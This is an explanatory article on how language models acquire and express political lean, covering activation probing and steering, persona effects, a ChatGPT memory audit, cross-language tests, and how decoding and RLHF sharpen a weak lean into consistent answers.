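Splitting the activations into simpler features supports this caution. Tam did this with a second network, a sparse autoencoder, which had 32,768 features, of which at most 64 could be active at a time. Five of the ten features that counted most towards party matched recognisable talking points. One responded to Republican attacks on the administration over the tax authorities, immigration enforcement and censorship, and another to Democratic messages about voting rights. Another feature responded to angry language from either side. The "partisan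 direction" may therefore be a sum of many smaller patterns, some of them about subject matter. Tam also tried the simplest possible direction, the line from the average Democratic tweet to the average Republican one, and its AUC was only 0.715.

### Steering the text from inside

A probe can show that activations contain political information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the activations while the model is writing and see whether the text changes.

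Kim and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's weights to the activations of the most predictive heads at every token. The three models wrote 1,134 short statements on nine issues at different intervention strengths. GPT-4o rated the slant of each statement on a seven-point scale, and its ratings agreed closely with those of ten people on a sample. Intervention strength correlated with slant at 0.61 in Llama 2, 0.40 in Mistral and 0.38 in Vicuna. Without intervention, all three models' statements leaned liberal on average.

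Steering worked best on immigration and abortion, and worst on free speech and trust in science. Kim and colleagues suggest that people take a wider range of positions on the first two topics. That would fit the mixture account, since a shift between camps changes little where the camps agree. Intervening worked in the early and middle layers but did almost nothing in the later ones. Steering more strongly than in the experiment made the text incoherent.

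Tam steered Llama 3.1 along the direction found at layer 18, using 150 unfinished sentences and questions on political subjects. The interventions either removed the activations' component along that direction or pushed it to the left or right. These four examples give the gist of what the model wrote:

| Start of the sentence | Pushed left | Direction removed | Pushed right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare for All would | give every American full health cover | be a step back for patient care | be a nightmare for taxpayers |
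| Raising the minimum wage to $15 would | raise pay for about 41 million workers | help low-paid workers but raise costs and risk jobs | cost the average family about $1,200 a year |
| Repealing Obamacare would | be reckless | cause a public health crisis | raise costs for people who are already ill |
| Packing the Supreme Court would be | a grave threat to democracy | a disaster for American democracy | a power grab by Trump |

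The sentences about Medicare and the minimum wage reversed their stance as intended, but steering controlled the other two only crudely. Both versions of the Obamacare sentence opposed repeal, and only the source changed, from a quoted Democratic senator to a list of medical associations. Under the leftward push, the model wrote that Barack Obama warned against enlarging the Supreme Court, an idea that comes mostly from Democrats. Under the rightward push, the text blamed Trump for the plan and then explained that a larger court would be constitutional. Tam describes the patterns across the 150 prompts but doesn't count how often steering had the intended effect.

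Many steered completions quoted real people from the appropriate political camp, but Tam could find no source for the quotations. In one, the Republican congressman Mo Brooks warns of a tax increase "in the range of 20–30%". One would expect this error from a text predictor, because partisan articles quote partisan figures. When a model imitates such an article, a suitable name and quotation are likely to come next, whether or not the person ever said those words. Steering isn't the only cause of invented details, since the model still gave the Supreme Court text an invented byline after the partisan direction was removed.

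The direction also affected answers to questions that don't mention politics. Asked for the best places to move, the model recommended Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when pushed left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa when pushed right. Tam found no partisan difference in its advice about cars or home energy.

With the direction removed, the model still leaned left or right on some topics. It produced a plain description of Bernie Sanders and a balanced sentence on the minimum wage, but its text on Obamacare leaned left and its text on Medicare for All leaned right. Tam also counts the Supreme Court text as left-leaning, although it calls the plan a disaster for democracy, which is a conservative position. Tam suggests that the remaining lean may be spread through all the model's weights, that partisanship may occupy more than one direction, or that later layers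 may restore what the intervention removed.

The mixture account suggests a simpler reason to expect a lean. Deleting a cue about the author returns a model to its average over all authors, which was 0.62 in the example above, not 0.50, so any imbalance between the camps remains. The comparison is only rough, because setting an activation to zero may add an unusual signal instead of just removing information.

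### One direction or many

Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, steered a model with probes of the kind that Kim and colleagues developed. The effects carried over well to a test of detecting political bias, but less well to simulated voting. Zhang infers that models store ideology in several partly separate structures, since a single political direction found in one setting would work in all of them.

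Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, found that the prompt can change what a direction means. They recorded Llama 3.1 8B's activations for 9,493 common words and measured where each word fell on 33 scales, such as good to bad and liberal to conservative. With no instructions, the words' positions on these two scales were unrelated (a correlation of 0.02). With a one-line instruction to respond as a liberal Democrat, words nearer the liberal end also tended to be nearer the good end (a correlation of 0.75). With an instruction to respond as a conservative Republican, the relationship reversed, and words nearer the conservative end tended to be nearer the good end (a correlation of 0.79).

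Seven other models changed in similar ways. The changes also correlated, at 0.64 on average, with the differences between two much simpler word models that the researchers had trained, one on liberal and one on conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails. A viewpoint in the prompt therefore seems to partly recreate the associations found in that camp's own writing, rather than only moving the model along a fixed scale.

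The political instructions also changed how the model represented the truth of disputed claims. Kozlowski and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish true from false statements on uncontroversial subjects, such as the genre of a film, and then applied it to disputed claims about election fraud, climate change, and other topics. For claims that liberals tend to endorse, the probe's median probability of "true" was 86% with no instructions, 98% under the liberal instruction, and well below 50% under the conservative instruction. The probe remained accurate on uncontroversial statements under both instructions.

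Some researchers hope to use such probes to check whether a model represents its own statements as true. On contested questions, a probe may instead measure what the current character would call true, whether or not it is. The character didn't change every answer, however. Even when instructed to respond as a conservative, the model rarely denied that the climate is changing.

### Opinions that the output doesn't show

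A prompt can also name a group and ask how its members would answer a survey question. In *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, Jahanparast, Hong and Chang (2026) did this for 22 demographic groups and compared the groups' real answers with predictions from the model's next-token probabilities and from a probe on its internal activations. The probe's predictions matched the real answers 52–66% better.

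The information appeared quickly in the middle layers and was still there at the end of the last layer. The model lost it in the final step, the unembedding, which converts the last activations into a score for each token. Jahanparast and colleagues removed most of the gap by retraining only this step of Llama 3.1 8B. They also identified features that were active when the prompt mentioned a particular group, and could move the model's answers towards or away from that group's by changing those features.

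Jahanparast and colleagues fitted the probe to real survey results, so it could learn how widely Americans' answers usually spread. The unmodified output step had no chance to learn this, so the result doesn't mean that the model already has accurate opinion figures and doesn't output them. Stated percentages also often match surveys better than next-token probabilities do, largely because of their spread.

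In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) tested more directly whether a model uses what a probe can read. The study measured how far apart 169 narrow groups, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29, were in Pew Research Center surveys and in the activations of Mistral 7B. At the best locations in the model, groups with similar opinions tended to have similar activations. The correlation between the two sets of distances was about 0.6 for combinations of age and party, and between 0.21 and 0.32 for combinations of race and religion.

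Yet replacing the entire identity in the prompt changed the model's predicted answers by less than 2% of their distance from the survey results, and not consistently towards the new group. If the model weighed cues as the mixture account describes, replacing a Republican with a Democrat should have changed many answers substantially. Predictions from a probe on one attention head were 21–31% closer to the surveys than the model's own answers, but they contained almost no information about which groups agreed more with a given statement. A probe can therefore predict survey answers better than the model's output does by better estimating the typical American's answer, without capturing how groups differ. This could also explain some of the improvement that Jahanparast and colleagues found.

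Mistral 7B is a small model, and a short label gives it little information about a person's views. A larger model with a detailed record of someone's views can apparently follow cues much more closely, as the post-trained Llama 3.1 70B did when Haller and colleagues showed it 60 of a Swiss politician's answers.

### What ChatGPT's memory does to election answers

Tam's title refers to the idea that a model infers its user's politics and reflects them back. The steering experiments can't establish this, because they used only the words of members of Congress. Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) tested the idea with ordinary users just before the November 2026 US midterms.

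CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a field audit of 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. The participants told the researchers, but not ChatGPT, about their politics. A browser extension sent the same questions through each person's account, twice with memory on, so that ChatGPT could draw on earlier conversations, and twice with memory off. The questions covered the candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and whom to vote for. Two AI judges, from Anthropic and OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favouring the Democrats) to +3 (favouring the Republicans) without being shown whether memory was on.

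ChatGPT seldom gives the same answer twice, so the researchers repeated questions to separate the effect of memory from chance. An answer with memory differed from one without it by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory differed from each other. That is about a tenth of a point on the judges' scale. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party, about the same as moving one answer in twelve by a full point and leaving the rest unchanged.

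The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of ChatGPT's 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant came mainly from what the answers emphasised, since their sources and tone hardly differed.

The audit is good evidence that personal cues have some effect in a real product, because it used people's own accounts and histories. But CITP calls the analysis preliminary, and the shift towards the user's side only passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The comparison may also understate the total effect, since a model often has access to a user's name and approximate location even with memory off.

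It is less clear that ChatGPT was responding to the user's party. Someone who has often asked about farming may get an answer about what a candidate would do for farmers, which the judges might rate as slanted towards the party farmers tend to support. The mixture account doesn't distinguish between responding to party and responding to an interest in farming, because a farmer's questions are evidence about their politics whether or not the model represents party. The difference matters to the user, who may have wanted an answer about farm policy.

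An average shift of a tenth of a standard deviation is far smaller than the reversals Tam produced. The studies used different models and measures, but the contrast fits the idea that post-training leaves an assistant responding only weakly to hints about its user. Steering changes activations directly, so its effects don't show how strongly a model reacts to such hints in normal use.

### Whether the language changes the answer

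The language of a question is also a cue. A text in Italian almost certainly has an Italian-speaking author, and opinion differs between countries, so one might expect a model's answers to follow the views of the public that speaks the question's language.

*Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* found little sign of this. It tested 15 post-trained models in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, using the same 239 voting-advice statements as Ceron and colleagues. Six models answered consistently enough to analyse. Overall, their stances in the other four languages didn't differ significantly from those in English. The clearest exception was environmental protection, which the models favoured more in German, Spanish and Italian. Differences between models were much larger than differences between languages.

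Similar answers could mean that a model has one set of opinions for all five languages, or separate sets that happen to agree. To find out which, the researchers trained two of the models, Phi-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, to agree with either left-wing or right-wing statements from party manifestos, all in English. The answers moved in all five languages, mostly by similar amounts. If each language had its own opinions, only the English answers should have moved. Training on right-wing statements had more effect because both models already leaned left on most issues.

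This shows that the effects of political training in one language can spread to others, but it doesn't show how. The models may convert every language into shared internal concepts, or English may dominate because so much of the training text is English. The training also rewarded agreeing or disagreeing with statements much like those in the test. In a smaller check where the retrained models wrote free text, almost all of them still leaned left, the left-trained versions most and the right-trained versions least.

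Other studies have found larger effects of language. Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that asking in a country's language usually moved a model's answers towards those of people in that country. Lim and Röttger's comparison of Chinese with English and Waight and colleagues' work on press freedom also found differences between languages. These results don't necessarily conflict with the European one. Even if a prompt's language identified the author's country perfectly, it could change the answer only as much as writers from different countries differ in what they say. German and French texts about public spending probably differ much less than Chinese and English texts about the Chinese government.

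The European study covered only languages with plenty of training text. It predicts that a model's answers are even less likely to differ from its English ones in languages with little training text. But state and public media make up a larger share of the text in some of these languages, such as Uyghur, which could make the answers differ more.

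## How decoding and post-training turn a lean into one answer

Suppose that, given a certain prompt, a model has a 60% probability of supporting a higher minimum wage and a 40% probability of opposing it. It may still take the same side every time people ask. Decoding, the step in which a program picks tokens from the model's probability distribution, can cause this without changing the model, while post-training can cause it by changing the probabilities.

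In experiments that train a model towards one side, the effect is very strong. The evidence on commercial assistants is more mixed, partly because developers now train them to give balanced answers. Researchers disagree about whether the assistants' political lean begins in post-training or earlier.

### Picking tokens from an uneven split

At temperature *T*, a program raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to sum to one:

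$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability, so a 60/40 split becomes 0.36 to 0.16, or 69/31 after rescaling. Greedy decoding, the limit as *T* approaches zero, makes it 100/0.

These figures assume that each side has only one way to begin its answer. If the supporters' 60% consists of three openings with 20% each, the opponents' single opening, at 40%, is the most probable token. Lowering the temperature then helps the less probable side:

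| Temperature | Supporting answers, if each side has one opening | Supporting answers, if supporters have three openings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 68% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 43% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 9% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% |

A small lean can look much larger when researchers count a model's answers instead of averaging its probabilities. In the survey of Swiss politicians by Haller and colleagues, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B gave "yes" an average probability of only 55%, but it answered "yes" 860 times out of 1,222, or 70%. Many studies of political lean use a temperature of 0, so they record which answer is most probable but not how probable it is.

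### What a reward does to a split

Instruction tuning, the first stage of post-training, uses the same cross-entropy loss as pre-training. If 60% of the example answers support a higher minimum wage, a model that fits them perfectly would support it in 60% of its answers too. The split disappears only if the examples all take the same side.

Rewards work differently. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. Developers then train the assistant to write answers with high scores, minus a penalty for moving away from the model they started with:

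$$\text{average reward} - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{new model} \,\|\, \text{starting model})$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and a larger *β* means a weaker penalty. Suppose there are only two answers, A and B. The starting model gives A a probability of *b*, the new model gives it *p*, and A's reward is higher by Δ. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to *p* is zero:

$$\Delta - \frac{1}{\beta}\left[\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{b}{1-b}\right] = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{b}{1-b}\, e^{\beta\Delta}$$

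The reward therefore multiplies the odds of A by *e*^(*β*Δ). With any number of possible answers *y*, each with a reward of *r*(*y*), the same reasoning gives the standard result that Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, use to explain their experiments:

$$p_{\text{new}}(y) = \frac{p_{\text{start}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}}{\sum_{y'} p_{\text{start}}(y')\, e^{\beta r(y')}}$$

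With a reward gap of 0.2, the results are:

| *β* | Rewarded view starts at 60% | Rewarded view starts at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 64% |
| 10 | 92% | 83% |
| 25 | 99.6% | 99.0% |

Sampling at a low temperature can only widen an existing gap between the probabilities of two answers, whereas training with a reward can also create a gap or reverse one. The two effects also add up. If training has raised an answer's probability from 60% to 92%, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 raises it to over 99%.

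A narrow majority can produce a reward gap of 0.2, even if no one feels strongly. If answer A wins 55% of its comparisons with answer B, the usual loss for training a reward model is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. At *β* = 10, that gap could raise an assistant's probability of giving answer A from 60% to 92%, or from 40% to 83%. If the assistant started at 50% and *β* were 1, the probability would rise to 55%, the same as A's share of the comparisons.

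The formula gives the best possible outcome for a model that can set every probability freely. Real training may fall well short of that outcome, and reward models may estimate the size of a majority inaccurately.

### Training a model towards one side

Dierking and colleagues tested what one-sided training does to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday dilemmas, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite cultural values. One is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the schedule open. The questions cover six pairs of values, including individualism and collectivism, and the researchers trained a separate copy of each model towards each side of each pair. They then tested the copies on new questions, including some on two subjects they had left out of the training, work and family.

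They looked for two kinds of damage. The first is default collapse, in which a model's answers concentrate on one perspective when the prompt asks for none in particular. The second is a loss of in-context steerability, the model's ability to express a perspective faithfully when the prompt asks for it. In the multiple-choice tests, a question counted as steerable only if the model chose the individualist answer when told to be individualist and the collectivist answer when told to be collectivist (or the equivalent for another pair of values).

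The first training method was instruction tuning on answers that all took one side. These are the averages over the 12 copies of Llama 3.1:

| Measure | Before | After one-sided training | After extra training on recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on which the trained side is the default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerable questions | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Questions on which the model recognises both perspectives | 76% | 11% | 94% |
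| Default stance in free text (4 is neutral, 7 is fully on the trained side) | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Following instructions in free text (7 is fully) | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

The first row counts the questions on which the trained side was the more probable answer, so a model that gave that side a 51% probability on every question would score 100%. Another language model's ratings of the free-text answers are better evidence that the lean was strong. They also show that the lean spread beyond the training format, since the copies were trained only on multiple-choice questions.

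The loss of steerability looks much smaller in free text. When told to take the side opposed to their training, the final copies scored 5.12 out of 7, compared with 6.28 before. They could still argue for a view they would almost never choose from a list.

A copy might fail to follow an instruction because it can't identify which answer fits the requested perspective, or because it can but gives the other answer anyway. To find out which, the researchers described a perspective and asked the copies which of the two answers expressed it. The copies failed this test on most of the questions they couldn't answer from the requested perspective. Further training on recognition alone brought steerability back to 95%, while the default mostly stayed where the one-sided training had put it.

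Recognition therefore seems to matter, but the copies probably hadn't forgotten what the opposing view was, because they recovered after a small amount of training and could still write in its favour. They may have learned to pick one kind of answer whatever the question asked, which would make them fail both tests. The researchers also point out that the two prompts have similar wording, so training on one may have directly helped with the other. The training that restored the copies also lowered one copy's default to 35% and left only 21% of another's free-text answers valid.

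A model can keep the ability to take the other side even after its default collapses. The researchers also trained GPT-4.1 mini with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which aims for the same optimum as RLHF without a separate reward model. The default collapsed almost completely at every setting, but more than 80% of questions remained steerable with the strongest penalty for moving away from the starting model, compared with fewer than 25% with the weakest.

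### Majorities, rewards and a political test

For RLHF, the researchers used Llama 3.1 and varied *β*. When the preference data unanimously favoured one side, that side was the default on 52% of questions at *β* = 5, 69% at *β* = 20 and 92% at *β* = 1,000. At *β* = 10, the two copies trained on each pair of values ended up on the same side in four of the six pairs, because both kept the side that the starting model favoured. This is consistent with the formula, since a reward that multiplies the odds by 20 can't overturn odds of 100 to 1. But by then the model gave the two answer letters only 13% of its probability, so the results for weak rewards aren't very reliable.

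They also introduced disagreement by reversing the preferred answer on some training questions. At *β* = 1,000, the majority's side was the default on 93% of questions when the data was split 75/25, about the same as when the data was unanimous. With a 55/45 split, it was the default on 70%.

The 70% is a share of questions, not a probability, so it doesn't show that the model was uncertain about any one of them. The reward models trained on the 55/45 data scored the majority's side higher on only about two-thirds of questions. If training made the higher-scoring answer the default each time, the result would be close to 70% even if the model were nearly certain on every question. The experiment also isn't a direct test of the 55% example above, because each question had only one label, not labels from many people who disagreed about the same pair of answers.

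Dierking and colleagues repeated the instruction-tuning experiment with 719 political questions from Pew Research Center surveys on which most very liberal Democrats and most very conservative Republicans had given opposite answers. Before training, the model gave the liberal answer on 82% of test questions, and only 46% of the questions were steerable. Training it towards one group made that group's answer the default on 93% of questions, averaged over the two groups, and reduced steerability to 31%.

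This time, recognition rose from 13% to 33% while steerability fell. Random guessing would score about 25%, so the starting model seems to have often picked the same answer no matter which group the question named. Extra training on recognition still raised steerability to 66%, with the default at 90%. Failed recognition may therefore limit steerability on political questions, but it doesn't explain why steerability fell during one-sided training.

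Ordinary post-training combines many aims and can make a model more responsive to its prompt, as it did for Llama 3.1 70B in Haller and colleagues' survey. Earlier research cited by Dierking and colleagues may help reconcile the findings. In that research, models relied more on prompt information that contradicted memorised facts early in instruction tuning, then less as tuning continued.

### How firmly assistants have committed

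The best-known evidence that a commercial model commits to one answer comes from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023). The paper introduced OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 questions from Pew surveys of Americans, and measured the probabilities that nine models assigned to the answer options. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, an early model trained with human feedback, typically assigned more than 99% of the probability to a single option. Its approval rating for Joe Biden was over 99%, higher than even Democrats gave him.

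The alignment scores show that text-davinci-003 leans liberal and also concentrates its probability on single answers. It matched liberals (0.721) more closely than very conservative people (0.661). But ada, a much smaller base model without that lean, matched liberals even more closely (0.798), because its answers were spread out more like those of real people. When Santurkar and colleagues exaggerated each group's most popular answers, text-davinci-003's distribution resembled those of liberals and moderates.

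Telling a model to answer as a member of some group usually improved its match with that group modestly, but the gaps between groups remained. The models trained with human feedback rarely declined to answer, with refusal rates as low as 1–2%. The lean also varied by subject. On religion, for example, text-davinci-003 was closer to conservatives.

Newer evidence comes from parliamentary votes. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, gave models the operative text of 2,701 Dutch motions, 10,584 Norwegian ones and 2,480 Spanish ones. They told each model to reply only "for" or "against" (or, in the Spanish case, to abstain) and measured its certainty:

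$$\text{certainty} = \frac{\max(P_{\text{for}}, P_{\text{against}})}{P_{\text{for}} + P_{\text{against}}}$$

A value of 0.5 means an even split, and 1 means one answer has all the probability. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini were close to 1 on nearly every motion in all three countries. Llama 3 8B had intermediate values, while Llama 2 7B and several other small open models split the probability much more evenly. The models' answers matched the votes of left-wing and green parties most often and those of far-right parties least often.

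Chen and colleagues interpret high certainty as a strong and stable ideological commitment, but it could also be a sensible response to the instructions. A model that may reply only "for" or "against" can't express doubt, so putting all its probability on the better-supported answer is reasonable. The comparison with small open models also doesn't separate the effects of post-training from those of size and training data, and both GPT models are now old.

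A model's certainty can also depend on details that have little to do with policy. GPT-4o-mini was almost certain of its votes when Chen and colleagues presented motions without a party's name. When they added a party's name to the same motions, the model became less likely to vote for those attributed to a right-wing party. Rephrasing the instructions made little difference to its votes.

A model's place on the political spectrum can also change with its role. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked 43 models to vote as members of Congress, as Supreme Court justices and as ordinary voters. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models as a legislator and among the most liberal as a voter, while Phi 3.5 MoE showed the opposite pattern. The models gave nearly identical answers when the researchers repeated a prompt at a temperature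 of 0. Because that setting is meant to produce such agreement, the consistency doesn't show that a model has one fixed ideology.

### Assistants that balance or decline

The reward formula favours whichever kind of answer earns more reward, whether or not it is partisan. Suppose a starting model supports a policy in 58% of its answers, opposes it in 38% and sets out both sides in 4%. If two-sided answers earn 0.5 more reward than the others, then at *β* = 10 their share rises from 4% to 86%. Post-training has again concentrated the model's answers on one kind, in this case answers that contain both views.

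Some post-trained models avoid taking sides more often than their base versions. Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) collected 4,600 posts on X by politicians from 23 countries for *Whose Side Are You On?* and asked models whether they supported or opposed each post. The models could also answer "neutral" or "not sure", unlike in the parliamentary study.

| Model | Neutral answers, base | Neutral answers, post-trained |
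|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.1% | 22.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 11.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 5.1% | 16.2% |

Neutral stances often disappeared when the format changed. Osman and colleagues asked about each post with five multiple-choice questions and also had the models write a reply and a comment. Few neutral stances lasted through all of these, so the stances that stayed the same were mostly for or against. In 1,460 of 2,000 cases checked with Gemma 3 12B, at least four of the five multiple-choice answers took the same stance. The reply and the comment both matched that stance in only 714 of those 1,460 cases. A separate model judged the stance of the written responses, but the researchers found that its mistakes explained only a few of the disagreements.

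Post-training made outright contradictions less common in Llama and Qwen. Excluding neutral and unsure answers, agreement between the multiple-choice questions rose from 70.1% to 73.9% in Llama and from 63.0% to 70.3% in Qwen. It hardly changed in Gemma.

The newer GPT-5.6 Luna took a stable side on some subjects but not others. It consistently supported 42% of posts by Russian opposition politicians and consistently opposed 2%. For Russia's ruling party, it consistently supported 4% of posts and consistently opposed 17%. It neither consistently supported nor consistently opposed the other 79%.

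Some models decline to answer when asked for their own political views. Aldahoul and colleagues usually told models to pretend to be American voters. When they asked for an answer "as an LLM" instead, several models wouldn't take a position. Those that still answered most of the questions mostly kept the positions they had given as voters. The audit of ChatGPT before the 2026 midterms also found very few outright voting recommendations.

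Developers tend instead to measure whether an assistant helps both sides equally well. Anthropic has published political bias results for each of its models since February 2025. Its current test has 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, and each pair makes the same kind of request from opposing political perspectives. In 2026, Anthropic reported that another Claude model rated the responses of its Mythos 5.1 model as even-handed on 98.3% of the pairs without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The improvement came from requests for humorous political stories and persuasive arguments.

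*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) includes a comparison between companies:

| Model | Even-handed | Refuses | Adds opposing views when asked for one side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 8% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 1% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 3% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 7% | 27% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 10% | 30% |

These scores are good evidence that most current assistants haven't lost the ability to write for either side to the extent that Dierking and colleagues' copies did. They are little evidence about default collapse, because an assistant that always supports a higher minimum wage when nobody specifies a side could still score 100% by writing equally good speeches for and against it on request.

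*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) found in a large human evaluation that the default responses of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama leaned liberal. But developers can change such defaults. Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.8 substantially more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing perspectives in political discussions. Today's assistants therefore seem less committed than text-davinci-003 was, but a user who doesn't ask for a particular side is still more likely to get a liberal-leaning answer than a conservative-leaning one.

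### The dispute over where the lean arises

Post-training may only make a left-wing lean in the base model more visible, or the lean may be introduced during post-training by developers or the people who rate answers. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) summarises earlier research as finding a stronger left-wing lean in instruction-tuned models than in their base versions, which fits either explanation.

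Aldahoul and colleagues argue that post-training is mainly responsible. They gave the base and post-trained versions of three models policy questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 Americans, and placed the answers on the same scale as the respondents', where negative scores are more liberal. In the 2022 survey, strong Democrats averaged −3.06 and the post-trained models about −2.75. Two of the base models scored within about a point of people who identify with neither party. The third base model, Llama 3.1 70B, was already at −1.73, between weak and strong Democrats.

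| Model | Leftward shift after post-training, 2022 questions | Leftward shift after post-training, 2024 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 | 1.6 |

Santurkar and colleagues' base models were usually closest to moderates, which seems consistent with this. But spreading probability widely across answers also raises alignment scores, so the models may not actually favor moderate answers.

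Several findings suggest that the lean begins before post-training. Ceron and colleagues found a left-wing lean in pre-training data and think post-training mainly refines what a model has already learned. In Lerner and Yvon's study of party texts, post-training hardly changed which political groups' words the models predicted best. The Pew experiment by Dierking and colleagues started from a model that already gave liberal answers 82% of the time. They call this the base model, but they use the term for whatever model their training started from, including GPT-4.1 mini, a finished assistant. The 82% is therefore weak evidence about models with no post-training.

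*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, a 2025 study of cognitive biases in language models, swapped instruction data between models and found that those that shared a base model had more similar patterns of bias than those that shared instruction data. This supports only an argument by analogy, since cognitive biases aren't political opinions and developers deliberately try to shape how assistants talk about politics.

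The findings disagree partly because the methods measure different things. Counting documents measures what a model learned from, perplexity measures how well it predicts a party's words, and a survey measures which answer it gives. Post-training could change the survey answers without changing how well the model predicts party texts, so both sets of findings can be right.

Weak signals from base models are a more serious problem for the claim that they are centrist. Aldahoul and colleagues found that the base models gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers. A model that answered at random would do the same, and so might one that always answered "support", since some of the policies are liberal and others conservative. When the researchers reversed the order of the options, the three base models gave the same most common answer over 85% of the time. This makes random answers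 and a tendency to choose the first option unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a tendency to answer "support". They had to drop a fourth base model, Mistral Nemo, because it always chose the first option. Haller and colleagues' base models similarly tended to favour "yes" or "no".

Aldahoul and colleagues also report that post-training made the models' positions more consistent, but this is largely the same finding in another form. They coded each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1, then used the variance of the answers to measure inconsistency. If *m* is a model's average answer,

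$$\text{variance} = 1 - m^2$$

so an even mix always has the maximum variance, and any shift of the average away from zero reduces it. The 43 models had an average variance of 0.60, which corresponds to about 82% of answers on one side. The measure can't distinguish a model with a thoughtful mixture of views from one that isn't responding to the politics of the questions.

But weak signals alone can't explain the whole shift. The scores were based on each model's most common answer to each question, which would have stayed the same if post-training had only sharpened the base model's probabilities, as a lower temperature does. Many of these answers must have changed sides, and they changed in the same direction in all three families and both surveys.

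The changes after post-training could have two causes. The example answers and preferences may lean left, as Ceron and colleagues found for OLMo 3's post-training data. Or post-training may teach a model to answer the question instead of continuing a quiz, so a lean it learned from its pretraining text starts to affect its survey answers. Comparing a base model with its finished assistant can't separate these explanations, because the assistant has learned both how to answer and which answers people prefer.

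Llama 3.1 70B is some evidence for a mixture of the two. Its base version already leaned left on the 2022 questions, and it moved the least. But when Haller and colleagues had it fill in questionnaires as particular politicians, post-training produced no general shift to the left. Post-training may therefore have changed how the model answers for itself, or as a typical voter, more than how it predicts those politicians' answers.

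A better test would give several base models the same instruction tuning, with all political content removed, and then survey them. If they still leaned left, the lean would probably have come from pre-training. Adding left-leaning, right-leaning or balanced political examples to the tuning of otherwise identical copies would show how much post-training can shift the lean. Until someone runs such a test on models of this size, the most likely explanation is that pre-training produces a weak and uneven lean, and post-training makes it stronger and more consistent in the assistant's own answers.

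## What graded probabilities do to accuracy

A model that matches the frequencies in its training text gives popular falsehoods a substantial probability. Whether this makes the model inaccurate depends on how people use the probability. *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) distinguishes two goals. In estimation, a model's probabilities should match how often people write each continuation. In response prediction, the best answer to a question should get all the probability.

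If only 70% of writers give the best answer, predicting what writers say and giving the best answer require different probabilities. A single model can still do both if the prompt makes the task clear, for instance by presenting either an unfinished sentence or a question.

Matching frequencies is also a poor way to predict an uncertain event. If a biased coin lands heads 70% of the time, always calling heads is right 70% of the time, but randomly calling heads on 70% of tosses and tails on the rest is right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

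For this reason, Wagner and Abend reject the common complaint that post-training makes token probabilities a worse guide to how often a model is right. A model that is 70% sure of someone's birth date should give that date every time. It can state its uncertainty in words.

### A settled fact that 30% of texts deny

Suppose that 30% of the training texts on the cause of recent climate change deny that humans are responsible. The evidence has settled that humans are responsible, but a model trained on these texts may still give the denials some probability. Krestnikov's models gave a consistent false rule about half of the probability when half of the solutions in their training data followed it.

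A model that matches these frequencies and samples at a temperature of 1 will deny the fact in 30% of its answers, possibly with complete confidence. If ten people ask, the chance that at least one gets a denial is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. But the sentence "about 30% of these texts deny it" would be accurate every time, because it describes the texts, not the climate.

| How the model answers | Wrong answers if 30% of texts deny the fact | Wrong answers if 70% of texts deny it |
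|---|---|---|
| Samples one of the two claims | 30% | 70% |
| Always gives the more common claim | 0% | 100% |
| Reports how the texts divide | 0% | 0% |

A model that always gives the more common claim is right only if most writers are right. Majorities can be very reliable when people make their mistakes independently. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right, for example, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But Wagner and Abend note that this "wisdom of the crowd" holds only in some domains. Political writers read each other and repeat their party's arguments, so their mistakes are far from independent.

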